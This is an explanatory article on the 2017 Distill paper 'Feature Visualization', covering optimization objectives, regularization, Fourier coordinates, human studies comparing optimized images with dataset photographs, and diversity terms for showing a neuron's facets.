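# "Feature Visualization" (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017): objectives, diversity and interactions between neurons

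## The article and its optimization objectives

Feature visualization generates images to help researchers find out what the parts of a neural network respond to. The network is usually an image classifier, a program that scores many possible labels for a photograph. Engineers choose a classifier's design, but training sets its millions of internal weights, and nobody decides in advance what each part will detect. A researcher picks a part, starts from an image of random noise, and runs an optimization procedure that alters the pixels until the part responds strongly. The finished image is evidence about what that part detects. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain in human terms how trained networks work.

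Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert set out the technique systematically in *Feature Visualization*, published on 7 November 2017 in Distill, an online journal known for its interactive diagrams. Olah drafted most of the text. Mordvintsev wrote the code for the experiments, which the three then turned into an open-source library called Lucid, and Schubert made an appendix with a picture for every channel of the network they studied. They wanted to know what a network, or some part of it, responds to. Much of the article is about the practical difficulties of getting a usable answer. According to the abstract on Google's publication page, they were surprised that the pictures were often limited by ordinary optimization problems with standard solutions.

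"Feature Visualization" distinguishes its subject from attribution, the other main line of interpretability research at the time. Attribution tries to identify which part of an existing image caused the network's response, while feature visualization needs no existing image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did both using the gradient of a class's score with respect to the image's pixels. To visualize a class, such as a dog breed, they altered a blank image step by step to raise the class's score, which produced a picture of the class in general. For attribution, they calculated how strongly the score depended on each pixel of a single photograph and displayed the result as a "saliency map". Some papers have used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

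### GoogLeNet and its parts

"Feature Visualization" uses GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. GoogLeNet set a new state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers of learned weights, and outputs one score per class.

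A layer is a stage of calculation that turns the previous stage's numbers into new ones. Most of GoogLeNet's layers are convolutional, meaning that each consists of many small pattern detectors, called channels, which the network applies with the same weights at every position of the image. In the published design, module 4a ("mixed4a" in the article) has 512 channels. Of these, 192 cover a single position of the grid below, 208 cover a patch of three by three, 48 cover five by five, and 64 work on a pooled version of the grid, in which each position holds the largest value nearby. Each channel produces a grid of 14 by 14 numbers, so the module produces about 100,000 numbers for every photograph. These numbers are called activations, and they are never negative because GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero.

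Strictly, a neuron is one channel at one position. The article often uses the word for the whole channel, which causes little confusion because a channel applies the same detector at every position. "Mixed4a, unit 11" means channel 11 of the module Mixed4a.

A layer's activation space has one axis for each neuron. Any pattern of activations is a point in this space, and any weighted combination of neurons is a direction. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, the point is (3, 1). The direction (1, 0) is the first neuron, and measuring along it gives 3. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two neurons, and measuring along it gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A direction that matches a single neuron is called a basis direction. The mathematics of optimization doesn't favor basis directions, and a researcher can make an image for any direction.

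The article's pictures form a rough sequence when arranged by depth. Google Research (2017), in its announcement of the article, described the sequence as edges, then textures built from edges, then patterns, then parts of objects, and finally whole objects. These five labels come from looking at the pictures and are not based on any measurement.

### From noise to a finished image

The method works because a network is differentiable with respect to its input: for every pixel, one can calculate how much a small change in it would raise or lower a chosen activation. Training relies on the same calculus but changes the weights. In feature visualization the weights stay frozen and the image changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write the update as

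x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t)

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, a is the activation to be raised, and ε is the step size. The last factor is the gradient, a list with one entry for each color value of each pixel, or 150,528 entries for an image of GoogLeNet's input size. The method is called gradient ascent. Each step runs a forward pass to compute the current activation and a backward pass to compute the gradient, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

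The article demonstrates the optimization on mixed4a, unit 11, with a series of images that runs from random noise to a finished visualization. Its standard recipe is 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts its step size. The update rule alone fills the image with meaningless high-frequency patterns, so every practical version adds some form of regularization to suppress them.

A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Its gradient is therefore its list of weights, and the best image of a given overall strength is a scaled copy of them. No such formula exists for deeper neurons, and gradient ascent on them may stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves although a quite different image would do better.

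Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) worked this out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the University of Montreal, and named it activation maximization. They looked for

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the neuron's activation, θ stands for the fixed weights, and ρ fixes the overall strength of the image. Without that last condition one could raise many neurons simply by making the pixel values larger. The networks were small by later standards. One set had learned handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the other patches of natural images of 12 by 12. The team started the ascent from nine random images per neuron and found, to their surprise, that most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

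Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to ImageNet classifiers four years later. In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post that made such images famous. They generated images of bananas from noise, constraining neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included muscular arms, apparently because the training images seldom or never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They made their best-known pictures differently, by giving the network an ordinary photograph, picking a layer, and amplifying whatever that layer already detected. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream* (2015), and the method is still known by that name.

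The central idea was eight years old when the Distill article appeared, and two of its three authors had already worked on DeepDream. The article's contribution was to lay out and compare the choices involved in making such an image, starting with what to maximize.

### The five objectives

The objective is the quantity to be maximized. The choice of objective matters just as much when searching a collection of photographs for strong responses, because the searcher must also decide which response to look for. Olah and colleagues list five objectives. In their notation, n is the layer, x and y the position, z the channel and k the class, and a colon in place of an index means all of its values.

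| Objective | Quantity to maximize | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | `layer_n[x,y,z]` | What does this channel respond to at this one position? |
| Channel | `layer_n[:,:,z]`, added up over all positions | What does this channel respond to anywhere? |
| Layer, or DeepDream | `layer_n[:,:,:]²`, added up over all positions and channels | What does this layer as a whole pick up in this image? |
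| Class logit | `pre_softmax[k]` | What counts as evidence for this class? |
| Class probability | `softmax[k]` | What makes this class likelier than all the others? |

The neuron and channel objectives produce images that differ mainly in layout. The *Native Objectives* documentation for Lucent, a software library for making such images, explains why. A convolutional detector responds to its feature wherever the feature appears. Lucent's channel objective averages the responses over all positions, so it rises with every further copy, and the pattern repeats across the image. Summing the responses would have the same effect, since a sum and an average differ only by a constant factor. The neuron objective counts a single position, by default the central one, and should give a single instance. Most of the images in the article come from the channel objective.

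Lucent also accepts a list of channel weights instead of a single channel, which lets users make an image for any direction in activation space.

The layer objective sums the squares of the neurons' activations, so it favors neurons that are already active. In a layer with two neurons, one at 5 and one at 1, raising the stronger to 6 adds 11 to the objective, while raising the weaker to 2 adds only 3. With a plain sum, either change would add 1. Because the derivative of a² is 2a, each neuron's influence on the image is proportional to its activation, and a neuron at zero has none. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues correctly describes DeepDream as activating all the units of a layer at once, but it omits this selectivity.

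The original DeepDream program implements its objective in one line of code, which sets the gradient at a layer equal to that layer's activations. In Jovian's copy of the notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the stated aim is to maximize the L2 norm of the activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Deep Dream*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, summarizes the idea as "make the rich get richer" and calls the line "a hack" that is not the gradient at all. That is too harsh, because the line gives the exact gradient of half the sum of squares. The gradient of the norm points in the same direction and differs only in length, and the program rescales its steps anyway.

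Repeating this step many times creates a feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the neurons that respond to birds are slightly active. The next step makes the cloud more birdlike, which makes those neurons more active. The result depends on the starting photograph and the layer. Mordvintsev and colleagues got strokes and simple ornamental patterns from lower layers and whole objects from higher ones. These objects were very often animals, because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals.

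Olah and colleagues present the five objectives as a partial list. They also mention objectives from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, and from model inversion, which reconstructs an image from its activations to see what information the network has kept. More recent work has varied the objective further. *SALVE* (2025) runs the same kind of ascent on features that a second, smaller network has extracted from the first, while *VITAL* (2025) replaces maximization with matching the distribution of activations that real reference images produce.

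### Logits or probabilities

For a whole class, such as "banana", there are two candidates. The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

softmax[k] = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

Olah and colleagues suggest thinking of the logit as the evidence for a class and the probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence. In their experience, optimizing the logits gave better-looking images than optimizing the probabilities, even though the probabilities are the network's actual output.

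The usual explanation, which goes back to Simonyan and colleagues, is that an optimizer can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of the other classes. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0. The first then has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. If the image changes so that only the two competing logits fall, each by 2, the first class's probability rises to 0.94, although the image contains no more evidence for it than before. Raising only the first logit, from 2 to 4, gives the same 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An ImageNet classifier has 999 competing classes, so an optimizer has many ways to raise the probability without making the image look more like the target class. Simonyan and colleagues tried optimizing the probability and took the resulting images, which were "not visually prominent", as confirmation.

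This is not quite confirmation, because poor images could have another cause. The article suggests that it may just be harder to optimize through the softmax function. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) had already pointed out that the gradient of a class's probability contains the probability itself as a factor. If the network assigns "banana" a probability of one in a million for a noise image, that factor shrinks the gradient a millionfold, and gradient ascent makes almost no progress at first.

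There is a standard remedy, which is to maximize the logarithm of the probability:

log softmax[k] = logit k − log(sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j)

The logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus the LogSumExp of all the logits. Maximizing this logarithm also maximizes the probability, but avoids the factor that shrinks the gradient when the probability is low. Olah and colleagues tried this, which they call the LogSumExp trick, and found that it did not seem to work better than optimizing the raw probabilities. They give no images or numbers for the comparison.

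This failure counts somewhat against the optimization explanation, but less than it seems to. The gradients of the probability and of its logarithm point in the same direction and differ only in length, and Adam, the article's usual optimizer, largely evens out differences in length. If the article used Adam here too, the two objectives should have given similar images whichever explanation of the softmax is right. But for the same reason, short gradients are a poor explanation of why the logit did better than both. The remaining difference is in direction. At logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient of the log-probability raises the first class with a weight of 0.33 and lowers the other two with weights of 0.24 and 0.09, which also add up to 0.33. Whatever the logits, half of the total weight goes into suppressing other classes. On this reading the older explanation is the better one, but nobody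 in this exchange ran the controlled comparison that would settle it.

The article adds that the problem goes away, whatever its cause, under very strong regularization from a generative model, a second network that has learned what real images look like. Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 system uses such a model. Each step moves the image toward realistic images in general and toward a higher log-probability for the chosen class, and adds a little random noise. Probability is the principled objective here because, by Bayes' rule, the probability of an image multiplied by the probability of the class given that image is proportional to the probability of the image given the class. Increasing that product with some added noise therefore amounts to sampling plausible images of the class, and the logit has no such interpretation. Allowing only realistic images presumably also leaves less room for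 odd patterns that only lower the competing scores. Nguyen and colleagues reported that the log-probability worked well, but they always used a strong image model, so their result does not show that taking the logarithm would be enough without one.

The choice between logits and probabilities also depends on what one wants to learn. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image made to maximize the logit for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two animals look alike. That image may be enough to show what the network treats as evidence for a hartebeest, but showing how the network tells the two apart requires an objective that takes the impala into account, as the probability does. Attribution maps show a similar difference. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), maps for similar classes, such as different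 breeds of dog, look very much alike before the softmax and rather different after it.

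## Optimized images versus photographs from the dataset

A simpler method than optimization for finding out what a channel responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the channel most. *Feature Visualization* places this search at one end of a spectrum and unconstrained optimization at the other. Photographs are realistic but contain the dataset's coincidental correlations. Unconstrained optimization avoids these, though the resulting images look nothing like those the network is given in use. Much of the research on feature visualization has tried to find a usable point in between.

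### Noise and three ways to suppress it

Plain gradient ascent produces high-frequency patterns even when the step size is carefully tuned. After very many steps, some of what the channel genuinely detects becomes visible, but the patterns still dominate the image. Olah and colleagues think they are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, often invisible changes that make a classifier mislabel them.

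Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand where the noise comes from, but they suspected two operations that shrink the grid between layers. One is strided convolution, in which a detector moves more than one pixel at a time. GoogLeNet's first detectors cover seven by seven pixels and move two pixels at a time, so pixels along each axis alternate between falling under three and four detector positions, which makes 9, 12 or 16 positions in two dimensions. Pixels that feed more positions tend to receive larger gradients, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. The other is pooling. When a layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value and nothing to its neighbors.

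The article groups the remedies into three families. One of them, frequency penalties, reduces the noise directly, either by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at every step. These penalties also weaken edges, which are legitimate high-frequency features. A bilateral filter does a little better because it preserves edges while blurring.

Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each optimization step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Even small transformations are very effective, presumably because much of the noise depends on exact alignment with the network's grid.

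Learned priors are closest to the dataset. The optimizer either searches only among images that a generative model can produce or raises the activation and the image's plausibility together. The results are the most photorealistic, but it is hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the prior.

### The Fourier basis and the recipe

Olah and colleagues thought their biggest technical contribution was probably a change in the coordinates of the search. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light (low frequencies) to changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and because this correlation is much the same everywhere in the image, the waves are uncorrelated with one another. This makes them better coordinates for an optimizer than pixels are. Olah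 and colleagues also rescaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and replaced red, green and blue with three mixtures of them that are uncorrelated in the training photographs.

The effect of the rescaling is easy to work out. Write each wave's strength as w · z, where w is its typical strength in photographs and z is the number that the optimizer adjusts. The gradient with respect to z contains a factor w, and turning the change in z back into a change in the image multiplies by w again. With plain gradient ascent, each wave therefore moves at a speed proportional to w². Since w falls roughly in proportion to frequency, a wave of ten times the frequency moves a hundred times more slowly. (Adam evens out the gradients, so there the factor is closer to ten.)

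In optimization, this change of coordinates is called preconditioning. It doesn't change which images are local maxima, but it can change which of them the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it acts as a regularizer or only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so perhaps it would eventually have reached the same image. But with every other regularizer switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise.

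The standard recipe for the article's images combines these coordinates with random transformations. It runs Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to five degrees either way, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the recipe to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. This suggests that the Fourier coordinates slow the buildup of noise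 but do not prevent it.

Their own method, MACO, does rule it out. Every wave has a magnitude and a phase, which sets the position of its crests, and people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO optimizes only the phases and holds each magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs, so it still uses the dataset, but only through these averages.

Fel and colleagues also found a trade-off between realism and activation in one transformer. When they removed the random transformations from the 2017 method, the average logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class.

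### The argument for optimizing at all

Optimized images are hard to make realistic, but Olah and colleagues argue that they have an advantage over photographs because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, so a viewer can't tell which part matters. Optimization adds only what increases the activation, so it doesn't need to produce the rest of the dog. Olah and colleagues also point out that optimization is flexible enough to show how an image would have to change for a second neuron to respond as well, or how a feature develops as the network trains.

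Photographs that activate a channel also contain things that merely accompany what the channel responds to. Looking at more photographs makes these less misleading, since something missing from two of nine photographs is easy to discount. But dogs' eyes rarely appear without dogs, so more photographs would not help much with a channel that responds to the eyes.

An optimized image may not contain only what causes a neuron to respond. An unregularized image nearly does, because the gradient drives every change, but such images are too noisy to be useful. Any regularizer adds something of its own, and a strong learned prior may well add a face around the eyes because it has learned faces. A pattern that causes a very strong response in an artificial image also need not be what causes the response in ordinary photographs. Even if the image isolates the right cause, people still have to recognize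 it.

### Experiments with people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure whether optimized images help people predict what a channel inside the network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they ran two experiments on GoogLeNet, with 10 and 23 participants. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either photographs or images made by the 2017 method.

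In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any references, they were close to chance (50%). They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. The second experiment found a wider gap, with 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did not score significantly better on channels that the experimenters had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones.

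So optimized images are informative, but photographs are more so. The test arguably favors photographs, because participants choose between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks treat natural images. That is a fair defense of the test as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't address the causal argument. In this task, participants can also use features that merely accompany whatever the channel responds to. A participant who has seen nine dogs and picks the photograph with a dog in it will usually be right, whether the channel responds to eyes, fur or the lawn.

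A score of 82% also overstates how well people understood the channel. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran this kind of test on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants should have fallen to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently by using the weakly activating references to work out what the feature was not. The gap between photographs and optimized images is more reliable, since participants could use elimination in both conditions.

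Comments from reviewers and audiences led much the same team to test the causal claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of each with a gray or colored square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the network's input image. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes, and not to the whole dog, should be able to do this.

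The experiment drew on 323 people recruited online and the two lead researchers themselves. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 68% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Simple rules of thumb also came close. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible would have scored 63%.

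This experiment is the most direct evidence on the causal argument, and it neither supports nor refutes it. The margins of error are three to five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, since it often can't cover an eye without covering much of the face. The two researchers, who knew the task very well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. When even experts gain so little from any kind of reference, one kind could hardly prove much better than another on this task.

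Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion test with 174 participants on three networks, including a vision transformer, using output classes instead of inner channels. Images made with the 2017 method did not help participants significantly more than no images, whereas MACO's images did better than those from the 2017 method. The study had no condition with photographs, so it shows progress among optimization methods but not how they compare with photographs.

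### Whether optimized images take the usual route through the network

The experiments with people don't show whether the fault lies in the images or in the viewers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the images without viewers. They used the 2017 method to make images for GoogLeNet's output classes, then compared the activations these images produce in each layer with those that photographs produce. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

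The optimized images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, the activations for cat photographs were no more similar to those for optimized cat images than to those for pizza photographs. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

Part of the shortfall in similarity may reflect a strength of the method. Two photographs of airplanes resemble each other partly because both show sky. An optimized image without sky would be less similar to them, but Olah and colleagues recommend optimization because it can leave out such correlated features. But this can hardly explain a score near zero in layers that respond to patterns and parts of objects. The comparison covers only output classes, and an optimized image can activate these through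 different intermediate features than photographs do. A channel in an early layer has fewer layers before it, which leaves much less room for such differences.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone could learn from such images. They treated a unit as a function from images to activations and assumed that optimization works perfectly, giving the images with the highest and lowest activations and those two values. If one predicts the activation for a new image by always guessing the midpoint between the two values, the error is never more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any neural network unit, another possible unit has the same two extreme images and values, but the rule's prediction for it is wrong on some image by at least half the range. One can't even be sure of predicting whether a new image's activation is nearer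 the top or the bottom. Guarantees exist only for very restricted functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns worst-case guarantees. Training does not pick units at random from all possible functions, and the participants who scored well above chance evidently learned something from the extremes. Reasoning much like the theorem's would also apply to a short list of photographs, since nine values don't determine a function either. The theorem does rule out treating the picture as a complete description of the unit. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations while leaving its behavior on photographs almost unchanged, so the visualizations are unsafe evidence for an outside auditor.

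Olah and colleagues never presented feature visualization as sufficient. "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding," they wrote in their conclusion, and they checked their own readings against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs too. These caveats answer the charge of overselling, but the claim that optimization adds causal information which photographs lack is still in doubt. Zimmermann's team tested optimized images and photographs together and found no gain over photographs alone, which counts against that claim.

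### Use and testing in 2025 and 2026

These experiments mostly concern a 2014 network and a 2017 method, and both have successors. The causal argument has changed less. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) repeats it almost word for word without testing it, and applies Fourier-based optimization to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The transformer's class images were more diffuse than the others and lacked clear outlines.

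Newer methods have mostly moved toward the dataset end of the spectrum. *VITAL* tested class images by feeding them back into the networks that had produced them. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave the intended label to only 21% of the images made by the 2017 method and 29% of MACO's, against 99.9% of VITAL's. The older methods can score low even though they raise the intended class's logit, because another class's logit may rise further. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. But VITAL builds each image to match the activations of real photographs, so things that merely accompany a feature in those photographs can reappear, and the method adds a separate step to filter out irrelevant background.

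Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the spectrum into a formula. Instead of one best image, they sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows they activate the feature more strongly. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, this distribution stays as close as possible to natural images. They criticize dataset search too: with a cutoff on activation, many of the selected photographs only just pass it, and a slightly different cutoff can suggest a different meaning. Their sampler relies on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to supply p(x), which brings back the old difficulty of separating the network's contribution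 from the prior's.

Optimized images are also used as an intermediate step that no person needs to look at. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) find the neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision, make a MACO image for them, and match that image to a phrase such as "whisker spots". With ResNet-50, the images preserved the original prediction in 92% of cases. With a vision transformer, the figure was only 11%, but it rose to 99% when they optimized for features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, had extracted from the neurons' activations.

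When researchers show people optimized images, they now tend to include photographs as well. In their main study, Colin and colleagues gave participants one MACO image, nine photographs, and heatmaps marking where the feature responded in each photograph. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. This avoids the flaw in the older test, where participants could answer by ruling out the other option. The task wasn't designed to separate the contribution of the optimized image from that of the photographs.

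Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) tested optimized images on people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen. They used two hours of film clips to fit a model that predicts this activity from the activations of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Then they optimized images in Fourier space to raise the predicted response of five visual regions, and showed the images to people in the scanner.

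In both people in the main test, four of the five brain regions responded more strongly to images optimized for them than to images optimized for other regions, though the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one region for the other. Images based on the average of four people also worked on a separate group of four, significantly so in three regions, including one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies. Nobody had optimized the images directly against these brains, so their patterns do cause responses outside the model that produced them. However, Shinkle and Lescroart compared the optimized images only with one another, and an ordinary photograph of a face might have activated the face region just as strongly.

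## Diverse images of one neuron, and joint images of two

An optimized image can mislead even when it shows something the neuron detects, because the neuron may detect other things too. A classifier that recognizes dogs should respond both to a close-up of a dog's face and to a whole dog in profile, though the two look very different. *Feature Visualization* calls each such kind of input a "facet". Ordinary optimization finds a single maximum, so it usually shows only one facet.

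Optimization shows only the extremes of a neuron's response. Maximizing the activation gives one extremely positive example, and minimizing it gives one extremely negative example. A dataset search can find photographs that activate the neuron strongly, moderately or hardly at all.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, and found that some neurons behave in distinctly different ways at medium and strong activations. For one neuron, they collected about 650 images across its range of activations and sorted them into categories by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it most had to do with Donald Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. An image optimized for this neuron would probably show Trump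 but not his associates.

Optimization can push activations beyond their normal range. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied it to two channels of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The activations reached 14.3 and 11.7, about three times the top of each channel's normal range. One channel's images mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur, while the other's showed butterfly-like shapes or just noise.

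### Earlier searches for facets

Running the optimization again from a different random image seldom gives a new pattern, as Erhan's team had found. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) therefore recorded a late layer's activations for photographs of one class and clustered them. The clusters separated "styles" that differed in scale, angle or color. Wei and colleagues then maximized the class's score, using each cluster to decide which neurons of the late layer stayed switched on. *Feature Visualization* inaccurately describes this step as optimizing toward the center of each cluster.

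In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) changed the starting image instead. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's center, and started an ascent from each blurry average. For "grocery store", this produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot.

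Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters themselves, and the starting image does not always determine the final one. Optimization that started from an image of stuffed peppers produced whole peppers. For one neuron inside the network, starting from a photocopier and starting from a truck both produced a yellow dog. Nguyen's later system avoids fixed starting images by drawing varied samples from a generative model. Olah and colleagues thought this worked very well but could be tricky.

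### The diversity term

Their own remedy, which Mordvintsev introduced and Olah refined, is to optimize several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards them for being different. This requires a measure of difference. Comparing pixels would be a poor choice, because the same pattern moved slightly to the left would count as new. Olah and colleagues borrowed a measure from style transfer, the Gram matrix, which they computed for each image:

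G_ij = sum over x, y of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The entry G_ij is large when channels i and j respond strongly at the same positions, and a diagonal entry G_ii measures how strongly channel i responds overall. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix contains information about which patterns occur together but not about where they occur. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images, a and b:

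C = − sum over a, sum over b ≠ a of [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖]

Here vec flattens a matrix into one long list of numbers. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. The optimizer maximizes C together with the usual objective.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In image A, channel 1 has activation 1 at the first position only, and channel 2 has activation 1 at the second position only. The channels are never active at the same position, so the Gram matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. In image B, both channels have activation 1 at both positions, so every entry of the Gram matrix is 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2. Written as lists, the matrices are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Their dot product is 4 and their lengths are √2 and 4, so their similarity is 4 / (4√2), or 0.71. The formula counts the pair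 once in each order, so C is −1.41.

Swapping the two positions in image A leaves its matrix unchanged, so rearranging the same patterns doesn't increase the measured diversity. Doubling all the activations in an image doesn't help either, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length.

The published code for unit 9 of mixed5a optimizes four images with this objective:

channel 9 − 100 × diversity

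Subtracting the function named "diversity" pushes the images apart, because the function returns their similarities without the minus sign that appears in the formula for C. The documentation for Lucent describes the same function as "penalizing style similarity". The weight has to be large because a cosine similarity can't exceed 1, while channel objectives in the published code reach the hundreds or more.

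### Three neurons as test cases

Diverse images are most useful for testing a guess about what a neuron detects. The ordinary optimized image for mixed4a, unit 143, shows eyes, and edges that all curve downward, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves. The main thing they share is a fur-like texture.

If this new guess is right, things other than dogs should activate the neuron when their texture is close to dog fur. Olah and colleagues checked this prediction against photographs and found it broadly correct. One photograph showed a spoon with a color and texture close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. The spoon alone would have counted against the idea that the neuron detects dog heads, but a viewer who had not yet thought of fur might well have dismissed it as an oddity.

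For mixed4a, unit 97, the diversity term produced four different patterns, all curvy. For mixed5a, unit 9, which is deeper in the network, it produced several types of ball. Another neuron's images showed cats, foxes and cars, which made Olah and colleagues doubt that neurons are the right units to study.

The diversity term pushes the images to differ, which can add features unrelated to the neuron. "Feature Visualization" gives eyes as an example. A missing feature is therefore better evidence than an extra one. If an image without eyes still activates unit 143 strongly, the neuron doesn't need eyes, but eyes in one image out of four may be an artifact.

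The term can also divide a neuron's facets in unnatural ways. For example, it may not clearly separate soccer balls from golf and tennis balls, because the Gram matrices don't contain those categories. Clustering photographs can give more natural divisions, though Olah and colleagues caution that it may be less helpful for predicting how the network will behave on different data. *DUNE* (2026) still starts from photographs. It collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and assumes that the unit's different concepts appear among them.

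### How much variety to ask for

The article gives no rule for how much activation to give up for variety. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. Their rule was to raise the weight on diversity as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

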